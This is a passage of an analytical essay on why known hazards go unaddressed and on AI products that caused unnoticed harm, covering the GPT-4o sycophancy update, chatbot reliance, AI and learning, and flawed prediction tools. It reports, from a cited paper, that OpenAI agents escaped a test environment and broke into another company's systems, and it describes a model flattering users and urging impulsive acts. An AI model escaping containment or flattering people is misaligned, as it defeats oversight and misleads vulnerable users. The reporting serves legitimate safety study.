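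*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the hazards in cases such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon" for social, political and economic reasons, and calls it a misconception that great disasters come as a surprise. One of its examples is Silicon Valley Bank. The risk department found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

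More research and slower release are the remedy if dangers are mostly unknown, but if they are mostly known, more research will change little unless the people who give warnings can also stop a project. The two papers overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues also blame poor safety culture for disasters, and Kroll and colleagues accept that parts of a system can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "known", because a hazard can be known to one engineer or inspector but not to anyone with the authority to act.

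### How organisations miss warnings

The British sociologist Barry Turner analysed 84 official accident inquiries for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters usually develop over a long period in which people fail to notice the warning signs, according to Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*. Turner divided the process into six stages, which the review article *Barry Turner* sets out:

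1. People share certain beliefs about hazards and take the precautions that follow from them.
2. In the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misunderstand them.
3. A precipitating event reveals the gap in the precautions.
4. The disaster begins.
5. People rescue what they can and make hasty changes.
6. After an inquiry, they revise their beliefs and precautions.

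Turner gave several reasons why people miss the signs in the second stage, the incubation period. They may be busy with a more obvious problem, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or be reluctant to fear the worst. The information may also be scattered among people who never share it. He counted an event as part of this stage only if people failed to notice it or misread it. He treated a warning that people recognised but handled badly as a different kind of failure. Turner's theory therefore gives less support to the claim that hazards were "well-known" than Kroll and colleagues' use of it suggests.

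The American sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways operators do not expect and may not understand at the time. Tight coupling means a fault in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, someone can reschedule the class. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a simple sequence. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

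Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and the instruments gave the operators confusing and partly contradictory readings. A maintenance tag also hid the lights showing that another valve was closed. None of these faults was remarkable on its own. Engineers cannot test every combination in advance, since even 1,000 components can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. But Perrow thought that such "system accidents" were a minority, and that most accidents in risky systems came from a major, preventable failure.

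Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, applied Perrow's theory to AI. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each one. Newer software uses a single neural network, so developers no longer have those intermediate results to check. Bianchi and colleagues considered AI complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output straight into another. They warned that connecting a language model to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car would tighten the coupling, and suggested loosening it by asking the user to confirm each action. They also added two risk factors to Perrow's. AI models are easy to obtain, unlike nuclear reactors, and they work correctly only part of the time.

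Their judgement about coupling is now out of date, because AI agents run code and operate other software by themselves. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI agents combined several security flaws to escape their test environment and break into another company's systems.

### Knowing about a flaw and getting used to it

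Turner and Perrow mainly explain how people fail to see a danger. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how they can see it, write it down and still sincerely believe they are safe. Her main case is the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and engineers had found signs of erosion on the rings after earlier flights. Because each flight had ended safely, they came to regard some erosion as acceptable. Vaughan calls this gradual change in standards the normalisation of deviance.

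On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the boosters' O-rings would fail in the freezing weather. The engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe. Their managers and NASA overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

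Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. Even 24 earlier flights with no sign of trouble would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The earlier flights were therefore poor evidence of safety, and the O-ring erosion found on some of them made that evidence weaker still.

Hendrycks and colleagues use Challenger to argue that disasters can happen without competitive pressure, since the space race had largely ended. But NASA had already postponed launches several times and was under pressure to keep to its schedule. Barkett and colleagues list schedule pressure as one of four causes of normalised deviance. The others are treating past success as proof of safety, dividing work so that information doesn't reach the people who need it, and letting regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

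Barkett and colleagues see all four at AI companies, where passing an evaluation and releasing a model without incident can make the next release seem safer than it is. They admit they have no direct proof. A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or may have learned something. To find out which, they suggest checking whether revisions tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' releases. Outsiders cannot confirm that a practice was dangerous until it fails, so the theory is easier to apply to past disasters than to present companies.

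Choo's review separates three ways in which a warning can fail, and they correspond to different meanings of "known":

- **Blind spots.** People receive the information but do not see it as a warning, because it conflicts with what they believe.
- **Risk denial.** They recognise a possible warning but explain it away or decide that the risk is acceptable.
- **Structural impediment.** Some people take the warning seriously, but rules or divisions within the organisation prevent an effective response.

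Choo's example of a structural impediment is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Film of the launch showed a piece of foam hitting the wing, and staff asked three times for pictures of the damage in orbit. Managers refused each time, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels. The managers also doubted that foam could seriously damage the shuttle, so a blind spot contributed too.

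### Asbestos

Nineteenth-century cities were full of wood, fabric and open flames, so fire was a constant danger. Works in Progress' *The Asbestos Times* describes how this created a use for asbestos, a fibrous mineral that does not burn. Factory workers who processed it breathed in the dust, which scarred their lungs.

The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when the annual report of Britain's chief factory inspector described the harmful effects of asbestos dust. In 1900 a British doctor blamed asbestos for the fatal lung disease of a 33-year-old worker. By 1918 American insurers generally refused to sell life insurance to asbestos workers, according to a timeline by Lipsitz Ponterio, a law firm that represents people suing over asbestos. The firm has an interest in showing that companies knew early, but it cites an official US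 government report on the insurers. Their refusal is telling because insurers lose money when they turn away healthy customers.

Britain did not regulate dust in asbestos factories until 1931. Three years later Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote that opportunities to prevent the disease had been "badly missed". Gee and Greenberg quote this remark at the start of their history, *Asbestos*. Legge added that he was judging "in the light of present knowledge", which leaves open how clear the danger had looked at the time.

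Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually appears decades after exposure. Strong evidence of the link came only in 1960, from South Africa, where some of the patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines. Gee and Greenberg describe a British surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 because damaged pipe insulation had released asbestos dust into the tunnels under his hospital. The inspectors of 1898 knew that the dust injured factory workers, but they could not have known that much lighter exposure could cause a fatal cancer.

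The lung disease caused by asbestos was known long before the cancer. This explains an apparent contradiction in the European Environment Agency's 2001 preface, which dates the first clear warning to 1898 but also says mesothelioma took people "by surprise". It also explains Murray's (1990) statement in *Asbestos* that the harms became apparent gradually during the twentieth century.

Factory owners could still have acted on what they knew. Enclosing machines and extracting the dust would have protected workers from scarred lungs and prevented some of the cancers that nobody yet expected.

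### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s American companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from "knocking", a form of uneven combustion that wastes power and can damage the engine. Lead was already well known to be poisonous. *Ethyl lead gas history* recounts that the Roman engineer Vitruvius wrote about the harm its fumes did to workers. Midgley, who developed the additive before he introduced CFCs, took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. Over the next two years more than a dozen workers died at plants that made the additive, some after violent delirium.

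The deaths led the US Surgeon General to call a conference in May 1925. Needleman and Gee call it the "one day trial" of leaded petrol in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, and report that many experts there warned of the likely health effects. The industry replied that factories could protect their workers and that nobody had shown that exhaust fumes harmed the public. A government committee then examined a few hundred drivers and garage workers over several months. It found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further studies, because low doses of lead might take longer to cause harm.

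The committee had identified the right question and recommended the right kind of research, but the government did not pay for it. Robert Kehoe, a scientist funded by the industry, produced most of the research over the next four decades. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls Kehoe the industry's designated spokesman and contrasts him with Patterson, a geochemist who argued in the 1960s that people carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural.

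As late as June 1972, The Spectator described brain damage from low doses of lead as a possibility. Later studies linked such doses to lower intelligence in children. The full harm was therefore unknown in 1925, but people knew which question they had to answer, and that lead had poisoned people for two thousand years. They also had alternatives, since General Motors' own researchers had found that alcohol prevented knocking too. Alcohol was less profitable because the company could not control its supply through a patent.

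Health was only one reason why leaded petrol disappeared. Lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust gases, so cars with them needed unleaded fuel. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the US Environmental Protection Agency also restricted lead on health grounds because it feared that engineers would develop converters that tolerated lead. Companies challenged these rules in court and lost. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, about sixty years after the conference.

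### The Boeing 737 MAX

The danger in the Boeing 737 MAX was much easier to discover. When its rival Airbus announced a more efficient aircraft, Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737. This was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane, and airlines would avoid expensive simulator training. But the new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

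MCAS was originally meant to act only in rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply upward. Boeing later gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could push the nose down repeatedly. Barkett and colleagues emphasise that engineers judged each change acceptable when they made it. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the system's successful use on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots.

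Some people at Boeing had noticed parts of the problem. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". In 2015 an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could not easily follow up on such concerns because it had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees. The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers.

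The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, off Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. In December the FAA estimated that up to 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on an update, and in March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people.

Before the first crash, different people held pieces of information that together would have revealed the danger. Adding a second sensor and telling pilots what the software could do were both technically possible. After the first crash, the FAA and Boeing knew that the flaw could kill, and they could have grounded the planes. The first crash is therefore a better example of Turner's incubation period, while the second fits the view of Kroll and colleagues.

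### How clear the warnings looked at the time

An investigator looking back on a disaster already knows which warning was right. In 1975 the American psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. He had people read a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those he told that the British had won gave it 57%. When he told people that one of the other outcomes had happened, they also rated that outcome as more likely. In a further experiment he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, but they could not fully ignore it. This effect is called hindsight bias.

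Hindsight changes how people judge precautions. In an experiment published by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski in 1995, 24% of people deciding in advance thought a city should pay for flood protection, while 57% of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to pay for it.

Studying only disasters can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 new products, 10 have a severe flaw. People warn about 8 of these, but they also raise similar warnings about 99 of the 990 safe products. Investigators who study the 10 disasters will find that 80% followed a warning, and may conclude that the dangers were known. But a manager who receives one of the 107 warnings has only a 7% chance of facing a severe flaw. Perrow made the same complaint about accident inquiries, which examine systems that failed but not similar ones that didn't fail.

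Managers should not dismiss such warnings, however. By the same numbers, a product with a warning is more than seven times as likely to be dangerous as the average product, which is usually enough to justify an inexpensive test. Withdrawing all 107 products would be much harder to defend. Warnings are also harder to assess when they are vague, like the unease expert testers felt about an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

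The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*, from 2013, concluded that there had been "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action" on leaded petrol and other health hazards. Hindsight bias weakens some of the evidence in both volumes. Most of the case studies concern hazards that proved real, and the agency chose authors who had worked on them. The agency tried to correct for this selection by also looking for false alarms, and it found few.

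But the factory report of 1898, the warnings of 1925 and the Boeing engineer's question all came before most of the harm, so they are not products of hindsight. It is uncertain how much weight a reasonable person would have given them. The uncertainty is greatest for the engineer's question, a single query in a large engineering project, and smallest for the second 737 MAX crash, by which time the authorities had an official estimate of the danger.

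### Whether good intentions lower scrutiny

People who believe they are helping may look less carefully for harm. The doctors who promoted DES ran trials without comparison groups, and the counsellors in Cambridge and Somerville saw boys who seemed grateful. Choo points out that people tend to favour information that confirms their beliefs, and a belief that a project saves lives may be especially hard to give up.

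A 2000 study by the American psychologist Melissa Finucane and her colleagues provides some experimental evidence for a related effect. Participants read about technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. Those who read that a technology had large benefits tended to judge its risks as lower, although the information did not mention risk. This suggests that a product's usefulness can make it seem safer, but the participants were not responsible for testing anything. The study also concerned perceived benefits, which a product can have even if its makers care only about profit.

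The historical cases are weak evidence because other explanations fit them too. Asbestos and leaded petrol were profitable, and the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume blames most of the historical harms it covers on irresponsible corporations. Benefits can also increase harm without affecting scrutiny, because a useful material ends up in more buildings. Scientific American's *Asbestos Revisited* (1997) argues that the asbestos problem would never have become so bad if people had not thought the material so good. That would be true even if inspectors had been equally strict with every material.

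There are also counterexamples. Regulators scrutinise vaccines closely, partly because doctors give them to healthy people, and Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide even though it seemed safer than other sedatives. It is plausible that good intentions lower scrutiny, but the size of the effect is unknown without a fair comparison of how thoroughly people checked helpful and purely commercial projects of similar size and risk.

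### When an accident becomes indifference

The painkiller Vioxx shows how hard it can be to tell when an accident became indifference. The American company Merck began selling it for arthritis in 1999. A trial published the next year found that patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on another painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out, because a difference between two drugs does not show which one caused it. But Choo reports that Merck's chief scientist had told colleagues by email that the risks to the heart and blood vessels "are clearly there".

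In 2001 outside researchers called for more studies, and Merck did not respond. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial against a placebo found that the drug doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. By then more than 80 million patients had taken it.

Under Critch and Russell's definition, harm from a project stops being an accident when its makers expect the project to pose a substantial risk and carry on. The chief scientist's email suggests that at least one senior person at Merck had reached that point by about 2000, though others there may have believed the naproxen explanation. By Grey and Segerie's stricter test of reasonable safety practices, the harm stopped being an accident no later than 2001, when Merck had a credible warning and a way to test it but didn't run the test. A company can therefore be negligent before it is indifferent, and it may stay negligent for years if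 it never checks whether a warning is true.

When a danger became known also depends on which harm and whose knowledge is meant. An asbestos manufacturer that left its workers in thick dust in 1935 was indifferent to their lung disease, but it could not have been indifferent to mesothelioma, which had not yet been linked to asbestos. The makers of leaded petrol knew by 1925 that their additive could kill factory workers, and they had good reason to investigate its effect on children. At Boeing, the engineer who asked about the sensor in 2015 had no power to ground a plane. The executives and officials who had that power knew by December 2018 that the flaw could cause another crash.

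## Which AI products meant to help have done unnoticed harm?

Some flaws in AI products have gone unnoticed for months or years, usually because the numbers that developers and customers were watching looked good and nobody was measuring the harm. Others are found sooner. The maker of a chatbot can watch how people use it from the first hour and restore the old version within a day, and one well-known flaw in ChatGPT did come to light quickly.

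### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI updated the model every few months, and the late April update made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

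OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover, for example, whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher training data.

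The buttons are informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also like to be agreed with, so the new signal rewarded some replies just for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that a model scores 5 on a scale of flattery, that users find anything above 10 intolerable, and that three separate changes add 2 points each. Any one of them gives a harmless score of 7, but all three together give 11. This may explain how the flaw arose. It doesn't explain how the flaw got through, because OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it:

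1. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results.
2. The safety tests that could block a launch looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
3. A small number of ordinary users tried the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it.
4. Experienced testers chatted with the model. Some felt that it was slightly "off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy as the problem.

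OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for some time, but none of the automated tests measured it. The company chose to rely on favourable numbers despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and no more than two further days to undo the release.

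The flaw was unusually easy to notice because it was visible in a single reply, it appeared overnight, and millions of people could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. If OpenAI had introduced the same amount of flattery gradually over ten updates, users would have had no such contrast, and the tests would still have missed it. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither estimates how many people the update harmed.

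### Emotional reliance and delusions

After the rollback, it was still unclear whether long use of a chatbot makes some people emotionally dependent or reinforces their delusions. In 2025 journalists described users who had lost touch with reality during long exchanges with ChatGPT, and in August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. These cases alerted the public to the problem, but they could not show how common it was or how often the chatbot had caused it.

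At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the checks before a release. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT first appeared, the company announced that its standard safety tests would cover emotional reliance, as well as mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also gave initial estimates of how many users show signs of trouble. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted them into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users:

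| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. Small detection errors can also distort them greatly. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, making the problem look more than twice as common as it is. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its method to a medical test for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

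Even detecting every suicidal user would not show whether a chatbot had caused harm. About 5% of American adults report in government surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many suicidal people. Some of them may be safer because they talked to it. To find the harm, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use a chatbot.

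Suppose the background rate of psychosis or mania is 0.07% and chatbot use raises it by a tenth. If the background rate were known exactly, then by the formula used earlier for common illnesses, about 1.3 million users would be enough to detect the increase. OpenAI has hundreds of times that many, so a lack of users would not prevent detection. Among 800 million users, the increase would affect 56,000 extra people in any given week.

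Experiments have only recently begun to test how chatbots affect their users. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The study also had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

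OpenAI can measure its model's replies much more easily than its users' health, and most of the improvements it reports concern replies. An automated grader judged 92% of the October model's replies acceptable on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the version released in August. These conversations are much harder than normal use, so the August model's failure rate among vulnerable users would have been below 73%. The August model, GPT-5, had itself improved on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that it gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often. The same statement listed long conversations among the situations in which OpenAI's safeguards needed strengthening, and tests of single replies are badly suited to finding that weakness.

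When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers. The protests showed that people valued GPT-4o, but not that it had been good for them, just as the counselled men's good opinion of the Cambridge-Somerville programme did not show that it had helped them.

### Better homework and worse exams

Students can also be pleased with an AI product that is holding them back. Teachers use homework as a proxy for learning, and it is a good one as long as students do the work themselves.

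In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when AI can do students' mathematics practice for them. They randomly gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help. One group had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes.

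During practice, the students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When all the students then took an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group. Practice scores would therefore have misled a school about both products. The students could not have corrected the mistake, because those who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

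The researchers found this harm because they tested for it with a comparison group and an unaided exam. But the exam took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the trial provides little evidence about effects over a school year. Studies published in 2026 address other parts of the question, and their findings are not all consistent.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Half of the adults had an AI assistant that already had the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, the assisted group solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 73% for people who had worked alone throughout. The assisted group also skipped more of the three.

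Part of that gap came from a design flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test without knowing any mathematics. The researchers therefore excluded only 6 of 191 people from that group, compared with 41 of 163 from the other, which left more of the weakest participants in the group with the assistant. In a second experiment, they tested everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

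The second result is more trustworthy and still suggests some harm after about ten minutes of help. But participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so some may have stopped trying because they were annoyed to lose the assistant. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers did worst on the final problems. Because they chose to use it that way, the comparison with people who asked for hints is not randomised.

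The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), covers 26,811 secondary school students in one Chinese county, about 80% of whom were using AI by June 2025. It compares the change in each student's marks after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among students who never started. Six months after students began, their homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower.

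Scores eventually fell by 24% in the high school entrance exam and 18% in the college entrance exam, but the full loss took about two years to appear. A school that tried AI for one term would have seen better homework, finished faster, and only part of the harm. Four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI, yet got high marks for it, which suggests they were handing in the AI's answers. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams.

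These losses are large enough to call for caution. A 20% fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations of a student's average score, but only about half that when measured against the spread of scores in a single subject. Nobody assigned the students to use AI. A teenager who is losing interest in school may start copying answers from a chatbot and also stop revising, and the comparison would then count the effects of both as harm from AI. The method assumes that the two groups' marks would have moved in parallel without AI, but students who still avoided AI when 80% of their schoolmates used it may have been unusual in other ways. The study shows that many students can get good homework marks while learning poorly, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the poor learning AI caused.

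One randomised experiment instead found that AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without it, and 5.1 points higher a week later. The immediate test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, also reported benefits in a randomised experiment with 334 university students.

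The way students use AI probably explains much of the disagreement. The undergraduates most often asked it to explain concepts, and they spent more time reading and less time writing. Those who had it do the work for them wrote better essays while they had AI, but the improvement was gone a week later. The high school students were practising a skill, and a chatbot that supplies the answer removes the practice. A single average effect of "AI on learning" may therefore mean little. A 2025 meta-analysis calculated such an average, and its conclusion suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in education. The journal retracted it in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis, GovTech reports.

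### Colonoscopy without the AI

Experienced professionals might lose a skill in a similar way. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and hospitals judge it by how many growths doctors find while using it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. After its introduction, the centres used AI for some examinations but not others. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence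 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the doctors had come to rely on the software, patients examined without it were worse off than before the hospitals bought it, and the usual measure would not have shown this. But the study was observational, compared different patients at different times, and included only 19 doctors. The doctors also did many more colonoscopies after the software was introduced (1,382 in three months, with and without AI), so they may have been more rushed.

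Another figure in the study also suggests that something other than loss of skill was involved. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they found before they had the software. Loss of skill could explain this only if it was large enough to outweigh the software's help. A change in the patients or the workload would be a simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues count the study among the largely correlational evidence, and Contractor and Reyes say only that its results are consistent with a loss of skill. A firmer test would randomly assign some doctors to use the software for several months, then compare how all of them perform without it.

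### Health care costs as a measure of need

Some AI products have harmed people who never used them and did not know they existed. In one well-documented case, American hospitals and insurers used software to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. The software ranked patients by how much it predicted their care would cost.

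Cost is a plausible proxy for need, since sick people generally use more care. But the United States spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have more difficulty getting treatment. The predictions could therefore be accurate about cost for both groups and still underestimate how ill Black patients were, even though the software did not take race into account.

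*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found the flaw by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records at a large hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for consideration. In that group, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

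The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps remained. The share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on knowing who was actually ill, which no model can fully predict. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group if the model predicted costs and 26.7% if it predicted chronic illnesses, though the patients were the same.

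The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. That figure comes from a test on past data and does not measure how many hospitals changed their software.

Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, demanding that it stop using the software or show that it did not discriminate. In 2021 Obermeyer and other researchers published a handbook to help organisations check their algorithms for the same mistake. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools. The flaw is now well known, but a hospital can find it only by comparing the predictions with patients' health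 as well as with the cost of their care.

### Toronto's beach predictor

Toronto already had the data it needed to find the flaw in its AI model for predicting beach water quality, and it collected more every day. The city tests the water at its beaches for *E. coli*, a sign of sewage, but lab results take up to 24 hours, so officials previously relied on the previous day's samples to decide whether a beach was safe. In June 2022 they began to rely on the model at Sunnyside and Marie Curtis, the city's two most frequently polluted beaches. It estimated current water quality from rainfall, temperature, wind and other data. Its developer, Cann Forecast, advertised the forecasts as 90% accurate on average.

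An average of this kind is a poor measure of safety. On a beach that is unsafe on 5% of days, a model that always predicts safe water is 95% accurate but never gives a warning. A more useful measure for swimmers is the share of unsafe days the model identifies.

Toronto used an AI model to warn swimmers about unsafe water. After the summer, journalists used the city's laboratory results to work out how often the model had failed, and published their findings in The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022). At Sunnyside beach, the water was unsafe on 50 days. The model identified 19 of them, so the beach was open on the other 31. The old method would have missed 23 of the 50. The city's health department confirmed these figures. Nobody seems to have counted how many swimmers fell ill, so the harm to health is unknown.

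Isabel Fleisher, who worked for a local water-monitoring group, noticed the problem within a couple of weeks because the beach was open after rainstorms even though the water looked filthy. She recorded the forecasts and laboratory results in a spreadsheet, and by August the forecasts had been wrong about half the time. The health department still called the model a significant improvement, according to the Toronto Star's *Safe for swimming?* (2022). The model's forecasts took precedence even when the laboratory found high levels of bacteria. The department argued that the water might have improved since the sample was taken, which was possible on any one day but could not explain a summer of disagreement.

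*The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, an article by Princeton computer scientists in AI as Normal Technology, states that officials never checked the model's performance during the summer. But Fleisher told The Information that the manager in charge had admitted at a mid-July meeting that the department knew of problems. Either way, the department did not act. Five days after the Star's article, it discovered that the model had been using faulty weather data for Sunnyside, too late to save the trial.

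The department also said its staff made the final decisions. But the safety notices at the two beaches never differed from the model's forecasts, so human review had no visible effect. The city returned to laboratory tests in 2023 and planned to have an improved model working by summer 2025, according to the City of Toronto's *About Beach Water Quality*.

The same article on risk prediction describes a similar failure in hospitals. In 2017 the software company Epic released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. One of its inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics, which doctors give once they suspect sepsis, so in the company's evaluation the model got credit for predicting cases that doctors had already spotted. Researchers at the University of Michigan published the first prominent independent test in 2021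 and found that the model did far worse than advertised and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Epic stopped selling the general version a year later.

### Who notices, and what nobody reports

In most of these cases, outside researchers, journalists and a swimmer showed that the product was failing before the developer did. They needed either records that the developer did not control or a reason to doubt its figures. People who depend on an algorithm's decisions often have reason to doubt them but lack such records. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) recounts that, despite their complaints, neither the state nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The algorithm had miscalculated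 the care of more than 19% of the people in the programme.

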